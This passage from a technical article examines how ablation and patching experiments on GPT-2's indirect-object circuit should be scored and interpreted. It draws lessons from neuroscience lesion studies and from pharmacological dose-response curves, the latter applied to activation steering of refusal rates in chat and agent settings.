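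An older technique creates the contrast run by adding random Gaussian noise to the vectors that represent the key tokens. Zhang and Nanda compared this with replacing the tokens with similar ones. On clean IOI prompts, the name movers gave an average of 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. Swapping one name for the other kept this pattern, with the names' roles reversed, but noise left the attention split 0.26 to 0.21 between the two names. Restoring the S-inhibition heads then gave a recovery of 1.04 after token replacement but only 0.49 after noise. Recovery was probably lower after noise because the noise had also disrupted other parts of the mechanism, though Zhang and Nanda present this explanation as tentative. They recommend token replacement wherever suitable tokens exist.

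### The unit

The experimenter can replace a head's whole output, which changes what every later component receives, or replace only an edge, which is the connection from one component to one later component. Replacing an edge has fewer side effects because it changes what only one component receives, but there are many more edges to test. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads and 12 MLPs, and about 32,000 edges if a head's queries, keys and values count as separate inputs.

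A circuit may include a head at some token positions and exclude it at others. Wang and colleagues defined theirs this way, and it contains only 1.1% of the model's head-position pairs. When they tested the circuit alone, they therefore also replaced the outputs of its heads at positions where those heads have no proposed role.

The effects of restoring components separately may not add up to the effect of restoring them together. In a study of how GPT-2 XL recalls facts, Zhang and Nanda restored 3, 5 or 10 neighbouring MLP layers together. The peak effects were 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sums of the layers' separate effects, respectively. A result from patching ten layers together is evidence about the group, and does not show that any single layer produces the effect.

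### Scoring the two experiments

The scores are easier to compare in one notation. Let M be the full model, C the circuit, and F the average logit difference over the test prompts. F(C) is the result with everything outside the circuit replaced, and F(M∖C) is the result with the circuit itself replaced. For IOI, "everything" means attention heads, since the MLPs run as normal. Then:

faithfulness = F(C) / F(M)

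necessity score = (F(M) − F(M∖C)) / F(M)

Wang and colleagues found a logit difference of F(M) = 3.56 for the full model, and a gap of 0.46 between the full model and the IOI circuit. The circuit alone therefore has a logit difference of 3.56 − 0.46 = 3.10, and its faithfulness is 3.10 / 3.56, or 87%.

This 87% is the share of the logit difference that the circuit retains when it runs alone. The share the model would lose without the circuit is a separate quantity, the necessity score, which depends on F(M∖C). With faithfulness still at 87%, the necessity score would be (3.56 − 0.89) / 3.56 = 75% if removing the circuit left a logit difference of 0.89, but 0% if the remaining heads could do the task just as well. The 87% is also not the percentage of prompts that the circuit answers correctly.

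A higher faithfulness score does not always indicate a better account of the model. Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit of 13 heads, half as many as in their main circuit, without the negative name movers, the backup name movers or the three "fuzzy" heads. It matched the full model more closely, with a gap of only 0.1. One likely reason is that it lacked the negative heads, which lower the correct name's score in the full model. Heimersheim and Nanda call negative components an unsolved problem for judging circuits, because a researcher can find half of the helpful components, leave out every harmful one and seem to have recovered everything.

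The necessity score can also mislead. In the intact model, the three name movers do the most to raise the correct name's logit. But when Wang and colleagues removed all three, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated, so the group's necessity score is about 0.05.

### AND gates and OR gates

Heimersheim and Nanda compare the two directions of patching using two small logic circuits, which show why removing and restoring components can give different results. Component C is active only when both A and B are active in the AND circuit, and when at least one of them is active in the OR circuit. In both circuits, A and B are active on the clean prompt and inactive on the contrast prompt.

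| Experiment | A and B | AND gate | OR gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean prompt, A removed | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Contrast prompt | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Contrast prompt, A restored | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |

With an AND gate, removing A breaks the behaviour, but restoring A alone does not bring it back. An experimenter who only restored components one at a time would conclude that neither input mattered. With an OR gate, removing A has no effect because B is still active, but restoring A alone is enough to bring the behaviour back. An experimenter who only removed components one at a time would miss both inputs.

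In transformers, a head that needs a signal from an earlier head resembles an AND gate, and redundant heads resemble an OR gate. Researchers who expect redundancy should therefore restore components or remove them in groups, as well as removing them one at a time.

"Sufficient" also has a weaker meaning in restoration experiments than when a circuit is tested on its own. In another example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the score for "Prize". If the contrast prompt consists of random words, restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize". But the neuron's saved activation already includes the head's contribution, so restoring it shows that all the necessary information passes through the neuron, not that the neuron could do the task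 without the head.

The stricter way to test a whole circuit is to run the clean prompt and replace everything outside the circuit. Restoring the circuit's components on a contrast prompt is less strict because, as Miller and colleagues point out, the clean signal can then also travel along connections outside the circuit.

### Completeness and minimality

Redundancy also explains why faithfulness isn't enough. Suppose a model contains two identical copies of a mechanism, either of which gives a logit difference of 3.5. A circuit with only one copy has a faithfulness of 100%, yet it omits half of what the model uses. Wang and colleagues proposed completeness to detect such omissions. The circuit and the full model should behave alike after the experimenter removes the same components from both. For any set K of components in the circuit:

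incompleteness = |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

If K is the whole first copy, removing it leaves nothing in the circuit, which then scores 0, while the model still scores 3.5 with the second copy. The incompleteness is 3.5, the largest it could reasonably be. A complete circuit has low incompleteness for every K.

Testing every K is impractical, since even 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole groups of heads, and found low incompleteness throughout. They then searched for the worst case by repeatedly adding to K the component that increased the score most, and reached values as high as 3.09, compared with the full model's average logit difference of 3.56. These sets mixed heads from several groups and were usually hard to interpret. The circuit therefore failed the hardest version of the test. The 13-head circuit did clearly worse on random subsets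 and whole groups, which is the main evidence that the extra heads belong. In the worst-case search, the two circuits did about equally badly.

Minimality concerns the opposite error, components that the circuit does not need. For a component v and a set K of other components in the circuit:

minimality score = |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

This score is the change from removing v after K has been removed. K is removed first because a redundant head may have no visible effect until its substitutes are missing. The criterion requires at least one K that gives v a high score. Every component of the IOI circuit scored at least 1% of the full logit difference, or about 0.036. This is a low threshold, especially since the researchers could choose a favourable K for each component, and an effect this small needs a confidence interval to distinguish it from noise.

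### How much the score depends on the method

Miller and colleagues classify ablation tests by six choices: the level of detail, the kind of component replaced, the replacement value, the token positions, the direction of the patch, and whether the experimenter replaces the circuit or everything else. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same combination.

They then varied the choices for the IOI circuit, whose components stayed fixed:

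- Replacing edges instead of whole heads gave substantially higher faithfulness. With edges, means and specific token positions, the median was well over 100%.
- Resampled values gave lower faithfulness than means, although the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads.
- Replacing activations at every token position lowered the score.
- Faithfulness rose with the number of sentences that went into the means, and was higher when the repeated name came first.

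The edge result is the hardest to reconcile with the original claim. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by replacing whole heads, so the edge test is closer to their hypothesis. A score well over 100% is also a failure to reproduce the model, because the circuit's output favors the right name more strongly than the model's does.

The percentage of the full model's performance that a circuit recovers also depends on whether scores are averaged before or after dividing. If the full model scores 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while the circuit scores 3 and 1, averaging first gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, with a mean of 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues obtained substantially higher figures by calculating the percentages first. The middle half of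 their per-prompt percentages spanned up to 50 points, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of per cent. The circuit matches the model on average partly because its errors on different prompts cancel.

Some of this sensitivity arises because different ablations test different tasks. Miller and colleagues showed this with Tracr, a program that compiles a known algorithm into a tiny transformer. One of their transformers computes what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Resampling replaces this information with an identical copy, so the connection appears unnecessary, whereas zero ablation destroys the information and makes the connection appear essential. Earlier researchers had searched for the circuit with resampling but judged the results against the zero-ablation answer,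 so their three search algorithms seemed to fail. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for both, all three algorithms recovered the circuit perfectly.

For IOI, zero ablation tests for a circuit that both determines that the next word should be a name and chooses which name. Mean ablation supplies the information that a name comes next, so it tests only how the model chooses between names. Either test can be right, but their scores measure different things.

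The problem persists in later work. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters). In their main task, the model sees a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" and must predict "D". The circuits are sets of edges, but many researchers test such circuits by keeping every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one selected edge. This looser test overstated the circuits' accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges.

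In Miller and colleagues' IOI experiments, by contrast, the edge test gave the higher score. The findings do not conflict, because the tasks, models and metrics differ. But they do show that no standard correction can convert the score from one kind of test into the score from the other, so a researcher who makes a claim about edges has to test those edges.

Some recent studies report both experiments. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, trained an agent to find circuits in GPT-2 Small by removing edges, and scored them by:

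faithfulness = 1 − KL / KL with every edge cut

If the divergence is 2.0 with every edge cut and 0.1 for the circuit, the score is 0.95. Unlike the logit-difference ratio, this score cannot exceed 1, so outperforming the model does not raise a circuit's score. Khadka also removed each circuit from the full model, which left almost none of the behaviour. Khadka then compared the circuit with random ones of the same size. For the capital cities of countries, a circuit of 753 edges had a faithfulness of 0.84 before the agent had any further training on that task. The study used only twenty pairs of prompts per behaviour, too few to show much about variation between prompts.

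Chang and Bergen also report evidence of both necessity and sufficiency, for small sets of parameters that predict the next token from the current one alone. In the Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, they kept 0.17% of the parameters outside the token embeddings and set the rest to zero. The remaining network's errors had a correlation of 0.96 with those of a simple table of word pairs. Removing such sets from full models severely damaged language modelling in general. The two experiments measured different outcomes, and general damage is weaker evidence that the model needs these parameters specifically for word-pair prediction.

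### What a good result licenses

If removing a component destroys the behaviour, and the replacement value did not itself cause the damage, the model uses that component on those prompts. If restoring a group of components brings the behaviour back, the information that distinguishes the clean prompt from the contrast prompt passes through that group. High faithfulness with a low necessity score suggests that the circuit can do the task but the model has another way of doing it, while the reverse suggests that the circuit is incomplete. When both scores are high, a researcher can say that, under the chosen ablation, the circuit produces most of the behaviour and the rest of the model cannot replace it.

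The IOI circuit's 87% score supports the claim that its 26 heads preserve most of GPT-2 Small's average preference for the correct name on sentences from the 15 templates, when the MLPs run normally and the other heads are held at their averages. It does not show how the model determines that a name comes next, what each head computes, or whether a different circuit would score as well.

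## Lesion standards from neuroscience: compensation, dissociation and their limits

GPT-2 Small does the IOI task almost as well without its three name movers, because other heads compensate. Neuroscientists have long faced the same problem when they infer what a brain region does from what an animal or patient can no longer do after losing it. A healthy region can take over the work of the damaged one, which then looks unimportant. The damage can also disrupt a healthy region elsewhere, making the damaged region look more important than it is.

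### Lesions and stimulation

A lesion destroys tissue to test whether a behaviour survives without it, while stimulation activates tissue to test whether activity there can produce the behaviour. A structure may produce a behaviour when stimulated without being indispensable to it. For example, electrically stimulating either the frontal eye field, in the cortex, or the superior colliculus, in the midbrain, makes an animal's eyes jump to a new position. But *Methods matter* recounts that permanently losing either structure causes only a temporary deficit, while losing both causes a lasting one.

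In neural networks, ablation corresponds to a lesion, and steering and some forms of patching correspond to stimulation. When Wang and colleagues inverted the position signal in the IOI circuit's S-inhibition heads, the model came to prefer "John". General damage would more likely have pulled the logit difference towards zero than reversed it. *Case Study*, the Mechanistic Validity project's assessment of the circuit, overlooks this experiment when it states that Wang and colleagues reported only lesion-style evidence. *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience* (van Bree, 2023) treats this kind of control as a test of understanding, on the grounds that a researcher who knows how the parts interact should be able to alter them so that the system gives output B instead of output A.

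### Silencing one region can disrupt another

Neuroscientists can also silence a region temporarily, for instance with a drug, which leaves the animal no time to relearn the task in another way. However, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, found cases in which temporary silencing was more misleading than a lesion.

Researchers trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Injecting a silencing drug into the motor cortex of five trained rats severely disrupted the skill. Yet rats with permanent lesions there performed it well when tested 5 to 10 days later, even though the lesions covered a far larger volume than the drug reached. In one rat that underwent both procedures, silencing impaired performance, but a later lesion had no effect when the rat was tested again after ten days.

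The experiments on zebra finches show why. An area called Nif sends excitatory input to HVC, which is essential for song. When Nif was silenced, adult birds produced variable, unstructured sounds like those of young birds just starting to learn. Birds with Nif destroyed did not sing for two days but then sang much as before, so practice cannot explain the recovery.

To see what happened in between, Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif on one side of the brain while recording from HVC. In the four birds that lost more than 80% of the area, HVC's activity dropped at once and some of the first songs were badly degraded. The song returned to its earlier form by the second day, and HVC's activity recovered by the third, within the normal drift of the recordings. The likely explanation is that HVC needs a certain level of excitation and gradually adjusts its sensitivity when Nif stops supplying that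 excitation. A simulation of HVC reproduced the pattern, although Otchy and colleagues do not exclude other mechanisms.

A region is called permissive if a behaviour needs its activity at that moment but takes no essential information from it, and instructive if it supplies information or computation that the rest of the system lacks. Nif appears to be permissive for adult song. The type of disturbance also matters. In *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences*, 200 milliseconds of light stimulation of Nif's terminals in HVC left the song intact in four birds. This is compatible with the result of a sustained loss of input, which is a much larger disturbance than a brief pulse.

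An attention head can also be permissive, if later layers need only its average output and zero ablation removes that average. A network with fixed weights cannot recover from the disruption as the finches did. Retraining would let the later layers adjust, but they could also relearn the task, a possibility that the finches' silence ruled out. Mean ablation is a rough substitute for the birds' recovery because it keeps the head's average output. If a behaviour fails under zero ablation but survives mean ablation, the component is probably permissive for that behaviour on those prompts.

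### Redundant parts can hide each other

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares the songbird result to self-repair in language models, because in both cases the measured effect depends on how the rest of the system responds. But silencing Nif exaggerated its importance for song, whereas self-repair makes a head seem less important than it is. A result from mice is a closer match for self-repair.

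While a mouse prepares a movement, activity in its premotor cortex predicts which movement it will make. Li, Daie and colleagues (2016), in *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, found that this activity quickly recovered after they silenced the area in one hemisphere, but not after they silenced it in both. They also cut the corpus callosum, which connects the hemispheres, and found that each hemisphere could maintain the activity alone. An experimenter who silenced only one side at a time could have concluded that neither side mattered much.

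Fast recovery can be evidence that several regions hold the same information independently. According to *Superior colliculus bidirectionally modulates choice activity in frontal cortex*, such regions soon correct a brief disturbance in one of them, whereas disturbing a single region that controls the rest has a lasting effect. Slow recovery is harder to interpret because it may involve reorganisation or relearning. In *Functional reorganisation and recovery following cortical lesions*, a preliminary study, macaques with a frontal lesion on one side did worse on a memory task and improved after about eight weeks. After a second lesion on the other side, they recovered only weakly.

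Removing the name movers and backup name movers together in the IOI circuit is like silencing both hemispheres. Suppose, with invented numbers, that removing the first group lowers the logit difference by 0.2, removing the second lowers it by 0.1, and removing both lowers it by 2.5. The separate losses add up to 0.3, so the separate removals miss 2.2 of the joint effect because the groups are redundant. Removing eleven heads is also more drastic than removing three, so the experimenter should check that removing other groups of eleven does not cause similar damage. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) describes a related test of whether a model's recovery from corrupted input depends on particular heads. The test flattens the attention of four, six or all eight heads in a layer, one layer at a time.

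When removing a component does not change behaviour, recording the rest of the system helps to show whether the component was irrelevant or other parts compensated for its loss. *Spatiotemporal constraints on optogenetic inactivation in cortical circuits* warns that researchers must interpret the behavioural effects of silencing in light of activity throughout the circuit, which they rarely measure in living animals. In an artificial neural network, they can record every later component before and after an ablation.

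### Self-repair in language models

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured the effects of ablating layers in a 7-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they compared the ablation's direct effect on the logit of the model's preferred answer with its total effect, which includes the responses of later layers. The total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers. It ought to be at least as large, since an ablation removes the layer's direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers.

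In one example from McGrath and colleagues, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made those in layer 20 contribute much more. They called this compensation the Hydra effect. It was strongest for middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. For layer 23 of 32, the size of the loss accounted for 92% of the variation in later layers' responses. This figure measures how predictable the compensation was, not how much of the loss it restored.

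Compensation is only partly a matter of other components taking over. Late MLP layers normally lower the score of the leading answer, and they lower it less when an attention layer has stopped promoting it. When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention at layer 23, almost all of the compensation came from MLPs lowering the score less, and hardly any came from other attention layers promoting the answer more.

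Ablating a whole layer is a large intervention, so Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads, and did so on ordinary text instead of a narrow task. Their measure is:

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and replacing its output with one from unrelated text removes that contribution. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Across a million tokens, many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair, but on average it was incomplete. For a single head, it varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the contribution removed, so that ablation improved the prediction. A single correction factor therefore cannot recover a head's direct contribution from the effect of ablating it.

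Some of this repair comes from layer normalisation rather than from a backup component. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the divisor shrinks and every remaining contribution grows. For example, if the correct token's logit is 15 and the head supplied 0.5 of it, removing the head would lower the logit to 14.5 if the divisor stayed the same. If the divisor shrinks enough to make everything grow by 2%, the logit is 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, a fall of only 0.21. Rushing and Nanda examined the tokens on which one head in Pythia-160M had its largest direct effect. The remaining contributions grew on 91% of those tokens after resampling, 99% after mean ablation and 100% after zero ablation.

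They estimate that this rescaling contributes around 30% on average, but they describe the figure as a share of the head's direct effect in one place and as a share of self-repair in another. For the head in the example above, the rescaling would contribute 0.15 on the first reading and 0.09 on the second. They advise treating the number as a sign that the effect exists, not as a precise estimate.

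The IOI circuit contains at least two other kinds of repair. *Copy Suppression* (2023) removed the three name movers and measured how each later head's contribution changed. The two negative name movers accounted for 39% of the total self-repair, because they then lowered the scores of names less. Other heads fit the description of a backup better, since they contributed little in the intact model and began to raise the correct name's score only after the ablation. But "backup" may be too narrow a name, because Rushing and Nanda report that on more varied text, the backup name movers sometimes move names while the model is intact.

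Why models compensate remains unclear. Wang and colleagues suggested dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages redundancy. Chinchilla shows self-repair despite being trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary, but it may still contribute in GPT-2. Rushing and Nanda tentatively propose that many heads can perform the same task, each responding to a signal that the task still needs doing. If the first head fails to act, the signal remains for a later one. But they have not noticed self-repair for previous token heads or induction heads, so this explanation would cover only some components.

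A search for circuits can still work when repair is partial, because an important head usually still has a larger effect than an unimportant one. The name movers are an exception because the repair was almost complete. The practical remedy is to report both direct and total effects. A large direct effect with a small total effect suggests compensation, and the experimenter can then look for the heads that changed. If both effects are near zero, the component is probably irrelevant on those prompts, unless it works through later heads whose loss the model also repairs.

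### Single and double dissociation

Measuring accurately how much damage to a component impairs a behaviour does not show that the component is specific to that behaviour, so neuropsychologists test specificity by comparing tasks. In a single dissociation, damage impairs one task and spares another. Many patients with amnesia, for instance, form almost no lasting memories but can repeat a string of digits normally. A double dissociation adds a second case in which different damage has the reverse effect. In 1970 Tim Shallice and Elizabeth Warrington described such a case, a patient called K.F. who could repeat very few digits but learned and retained new material normally.

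The second case matters because one task may be more easily impaired than the other. If lasting memory needed more of a shared resource than digit repetition did, mild damage would impair lasting memory first. That would explain the amnesic patients but not K.F., since damage to the same resource should not impair the less demanding task and spare the more demanding one.

To test the IOI circuit this way, researchers need a second circuit and a second task, such as subject–verb agreement ("the keys are", not "the keys is"). The numbers below are invented. Each is the share of its normal logit difference that the model loses after mean ablation.

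| Circuit removed | Loss on IOI | Loss on agreement |
|---|---|---|
| IOI circuit | 80% | 5% |
| Agreement circuit | 10% | 70% |

The top row alone is a single dissociation. It suggests that the IOI circuit is specific, but agreement might just be an easier task, or self-repair might protect it better. The bottom row makes that unlikely, because it shows that agreement can be disrupted. Together, the rows form a double dissociation. If removing the agreement circuit had also reduced IOI performance by 60%, that circuit might contain components that both tasks need, and the IOI result would remain a single dissociation.

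As in any ablation, the result can depend on the metric. A model that starts with a wide margin on agreement could lose half of it and still answer every question correctly, so the task would look spared if researchers measured accuracy but damaged if they measured the logit difference. Researchers should also decide beforehand how small a loss must be to count as "spared".

No such table exists for the real circuit. *Case Study* sets out a matrix of three circuits and four tasks but fills only one of its twelve cells, with the claim that removing the IOI circuit lowers performance on IOI by 87%. That figure is actually the circuit's faithfulness, which comes from a different experiment. *Case Study* also calls the existing evidence a single dissociation, but that would require a task that still works after the circuit is removed, and the paper reports none.

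### Dissociation without separate modules

Neuropsychologists once commonly read a double dissociation as evidence of two modules, each dedicated to its own function. David Plaut challenged that reading in 1995 with an artificial neural network that pronounced written words by first working out their meanings. Damage to one set of connections impaired abstract words more than concrete ones, while severe damage to another set had the opposite effect. Yet the network had no separate component for either kind of word. Concrete words had richer meanings in the simulation, so they relied more on the connections that cleaned up a partly correct meaning. Plaut also found that lesions of the same size in the same place had different effects, so two single cases could differ by chance.

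One reply is that small networks exaggerate the problem. John Bullinaria and Nick Chater argued in 1995 that when a network has few units, losing one or two can by chance impair one task more than another. They expected such accidents to average out in larger networks that spread their processing widely, leaving only single dissociations. Another reply, from Max Coltheart and Martin Davies, is that separate modules may be the best available explanation of a double dissociation, even though a double dissociation was never meant to prove that modules exist.

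The first reply addresses the worry about chance better than the one about structure. The two sets of connections in Plaut's network did contribute differently, but the difference did not match the distinction between abstract and concrete words. Likewise, the invented table would support the claim that one group of heads matters more for IOI and the other more for agreement, but not the claim that GPT-2 Small has a module for indirect objects. Researchers can test for chance directly by removing many random halves of each circuit. If the pattern depends on which half they remove, a few heads are responsible for it, and the whole circuit is the wrong unit of analysis.

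### Lesions in a microprocessor

Nobody can check the conclusions of a brain lesion study against a complete description of how the brain works. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording therefore applied neuroscientific methods to a system that engineers already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they simulated the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and games consoles, down to its roughly 3,500 transistors. They treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's "behaviours". They then disabled one transistor at a time and recorded whether the chip could still start each game.

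Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, while disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some of the remaining transistors, about a tenth of the total, were necessary for just one game. By the usual logic of lesion studies, a transistor necessary only for *Donkey Kong* is a "Donkey Kong transistor", and together with a "Space Invaders transistor" it gives a clean double dissociation.

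The results are correct, but the labels are false because no transistor in the chip is devoted to a game. Each transistor takes part in some elementary operation, such as adding two binary digits or storing a value, and removing it stops a game whose program needs that operation. A different set of games would have produced different labels. Better data of the same kind would not have helped, since the experimenters already had exact control, no noise and access to every transistor. They lacked the intermediate level of description, at which groups of transistors form adders and registers.

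The comparison is limited because a processor has much less redundancy than a brain or a language model, and neuroscientists seldom lesion single cells and then name them after a task. Still, the study exposes a weakness in the invented table above. Researchers chose IOI and subject–verb agreement as tasks, and these may be as far from the model's actual operations as *Donkey Kong* is from what an adder does. It would be better to choose tasks based on the proposed function. If name movers copy names, removing them should also impair a task that requires copying a name but involves no giving or receiving. It should not impair a task that has the same grammar but an answer that the model cannot copy from the sentence. More generally, Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation that a component performs, then working out what should change and what should not.

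### Networks as experimental subjects

McGrath and colleagues observe that the difficulties and advantages of causal analysis in neural networks are almost the opposite of those in most real-world settings. Researchers know every connection in a network and its exact strength. They can read all the activations at once, change any of them, undo the change and repeat the experiment on the same input. A damaged brain cannot be restored to its earlier state, and two lesions are never quite the same. Some cautions from neuroscience therefore matter less for networks. Researchers don't have to account for a drug spreading to a neighbouring area or an animal performing unusually badly that day, and they can study the combined effect of several lesions without a second operation.

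A network with fixed weights responds to an ablation in the same way no matter how much time passes. This removes another complication but also a source of evidence. In the zebra finches, side effects faded over time and the lasting contribution of the lesioned area became visible. In a fixed network, researchers have to separate side effects from lasting contributions by varying the replacement value and tracing what changes downstream.

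Compared with brains, neural networks are at the greatest disadvantage when researchers must decide what counts as a part. Before neuroscientists lesioned Nif, they had independent reasons to treat it as a unit, including its position and its connections to HVC. Brain areas may also differ in cell type and development. Engineers fix a transformer's heads and layers before training, and each need not learn a single function. McGrath and colleagues accept that their choice of whole layers was probably too coarse. A circuit of 26 heads has even less independent support as a unit, because researchers selected the heads with the same kind of intervention they used to test the circuit.

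Copies of a model saved during training can partly substitute for developmental evidence. Researchers can use them to check whether the heads in a proposed circuit acquire their roles together and whether the behaviour appears at the same time. *Case Study* lists this among the tests that nobody has yet applied to the IOI circuit.

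## Dose, potency and selectivity: standards from pharmacology and their limits

Removing a component is an all-or-nothing test. It can show that a model needs the component, but not how the behaviour changes as the component's signal grows or shrinks. Pharmacologists give a drug at many doses and plot the size of the effect against the dose, which produces a dose–response curve. Researchers can do the same with steering, since they choose how strongly to add a direction. They can also grade a patch by inserting a mixture of two activations:

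inserted value = (1 − λ) × contrast value + λ × clean value

At λ = 0 nothing changes, and λ = 1 is an ordinary patch.

Wang and colleagues' work on the IOI circuit provides two points on a similar curve. The logit difference was 3.55 with the original position signal in the S-inhibition heads and −0.99 with the signal inverted. If the response is linear, an even mixture of the two signals should give (3.55 − 0.99) / 2 = 1.28. If later heads respond to the signal like a switch, the logit difference should stay near one of the two measured values for most of the range and then change abruptly. Both accounts fit the published points, so distinguishing them requires measurements at intermediate doses.

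### Affinity, efficacy and receptor reserve

The mathematics of dose–response curves comes from the study of binding. In 1910 the physiologist A. V. Hill fitted an equation to the way haemoglobin takes up oxygen. In 1926 A. J. Clark applied a simple version to the effect of acetylcholine on frog muscle. Clark assumed that a drug binds to receptors and that the response is proportional to the share of receptors it occupies:

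share occupied = D / (D + K)

D is the drug's concentration and K is the concentration at which it occupies half the receptors. A drug with a low K has a high affinity. Raising D from K to 9K raises occupancy from 50% to only 90%, so each further increase in concentration adds less.

Clark's assumption was too simple, because some drugs produce only a weak response even when they occupy every receptor. In 1956 R. P. Stephenson therefore separated affinity, how readily a drug binds, from efficacy, how strongly it acts once bound. He also argued that a drug with high efficacy can produce the maximum response while occupying only a few of the receptors, leaving the rest as a receptor reserve.

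A receptor reserve makes the dose-response curve a poor guide to binding. Suppose a tissue's response is proportional to the number of occupied receptors until 10% are occupied, when it reaches its maximum. Half the maximum response then requires 5% occupancy, which the drug reaches at D = K/19. If a poison destroys half the receptors, the drug can still produce the full response, but half the maximum now requires it to occupy 10% of the surviving receptors, which happens at D = K/9. The curve shifts right by a factor of about two and its maximum stays the same, although the drug binds as well as before.

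Redundant attention heads may behave like a receptor reserve. If several heads read the same signal, ablating half of them might leave the effect of a strong dose intact and only raise the dose needed to produce it. An experimenter who tested only one strong dose would conclude that the ablated heads did nothing.

### The four-parameter curve

Pharmacologists usually fit their measurements with a four-parameter logistic curve:

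response = E₀ + (Eₘₐₓ − E₀) / (1 + (EC50 / D)ⁿ)

- E₀ is the response without the drug.
- Eₘₐₓ is the response that the curve approaches at high doses.
- EC50 is the dose that takes the response halfway from E₀ to Eₘₐₓ.
- n, the Hill coefficient, sets how steeply the curve rises around the EC50.

A drug with a low EC50 is potent. A drug's efficacy, in the looser sense that suits a fitted curve, is the curve's height, Eₘₐₓ − E₀.

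For example, suppose steering raises a model's refusal rate from 10% towards a ceiling of 90%, with an EC50 of 5 and n = 4. The model refuses 15% of requests at strength 2.5, 50% at strength 5 and 85% at strength 10. With n = 1 the curve is flatter, and the model refuses 37% of requests at strength 2.5 and 63% at strength 10.

To test whether steering works equally well in a new setting, researchers often compare its effects at a single strength. The next table shows what this can miss, using the same invented curve with n = 4. Effects are in percentage points above the baseline.

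| Setting | Effect at strength 5 | Effect at strength 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Original (EC50 5, maximum effect 80) | 40 | 80 |
| Lower potency (EC50 6, maximum effect 80) | 26 | 79 |
| Lower efficacy (EC50 5, maximum effect 52) | 26 | 52 |

At strength 5, the new setting has 0.65 times the original effect whether potency or efficacy has fallen. At strength 20, the ratio is about 1 if only potency has fallen, so the loss can't be detected at that strength. An experimenter needs to test several strengths to tell the two cases apart.

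### Steering the same model in chat and as an agent

Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, ran this comparison on real models. Developers usually choose a steering strength in single-turn chat but may then use the model as an agent, which works through several turns and calls tools. Pinto gave each model about 200 requests, the same ones in both settings, and fitted a four-parameter curve for each setting. In the cases below, steering makes the model refuse more often, and the midpoint is the fitted EC50.

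| Model | Midpoint in chat | Midpoint as agent | Agent ÷ chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.841 | 5.854 | 1.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.008 | 20.640 | 0.63 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2,319.795 | 1,433.729 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.763 | 17.526 | 0.99 |

Llama needed a 21% larger dose to reach half its maximum effect as an agent than in chat, while Qwen2.5-7B needed a 37% smaller one. The ratio of the agent effect to the chat effect varied with steering strength, from 0.067 to 1.108 for Llama and from 10.050 down to 0.835 for Qwen2.5-7B. It was 1.002 for Llama at strength 9 and 1.040 for Qwen2.5-7B at strength 53, and either figure alone would suggest that steering had carried over almost unchanged. Ratios near 1 are expected at these strengths because both are well above the midpoints, where the curves have flattened.

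Pinto found this pair by scanning 80 comparisons between a positive and a negative shift. In nine of them, the intervals for the ratio overlapped. The example shows that a single-dose ratio can hide opposite changes in potency, but not how often researchers make this mistake.

The cause of the shifts is unclear. The same nominal strength may move the activations by different amounts in the two settings, but this doesn't explain the shift in Llama. Each unit of strength moved Llama's activations 19.3% further in the agent setting, which should have lowered the midpoint there, but the midpoint rose. The chat prompt also contained an instruction that encouraged compliance and the agent prompt did not, so this difference, rather than the agent format, may have caused part of the shifts.

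The Llama result is also fragile. When the fit includes every strength, the shift is +1.013, with a 95% interval of 0.777 to 1.273. Under a stricter rule that drops the highest strengths, the interval widens to −0.034 to 1.587, which includes zero. Llama is the only model with a credible upward shift, so the claim that potency can move in either direction depends on this result. An autonomous AI research system designed and ran most of the work under Pinto's direction, which is another reason to want an independent replication.

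### A midpoint from collapsed output

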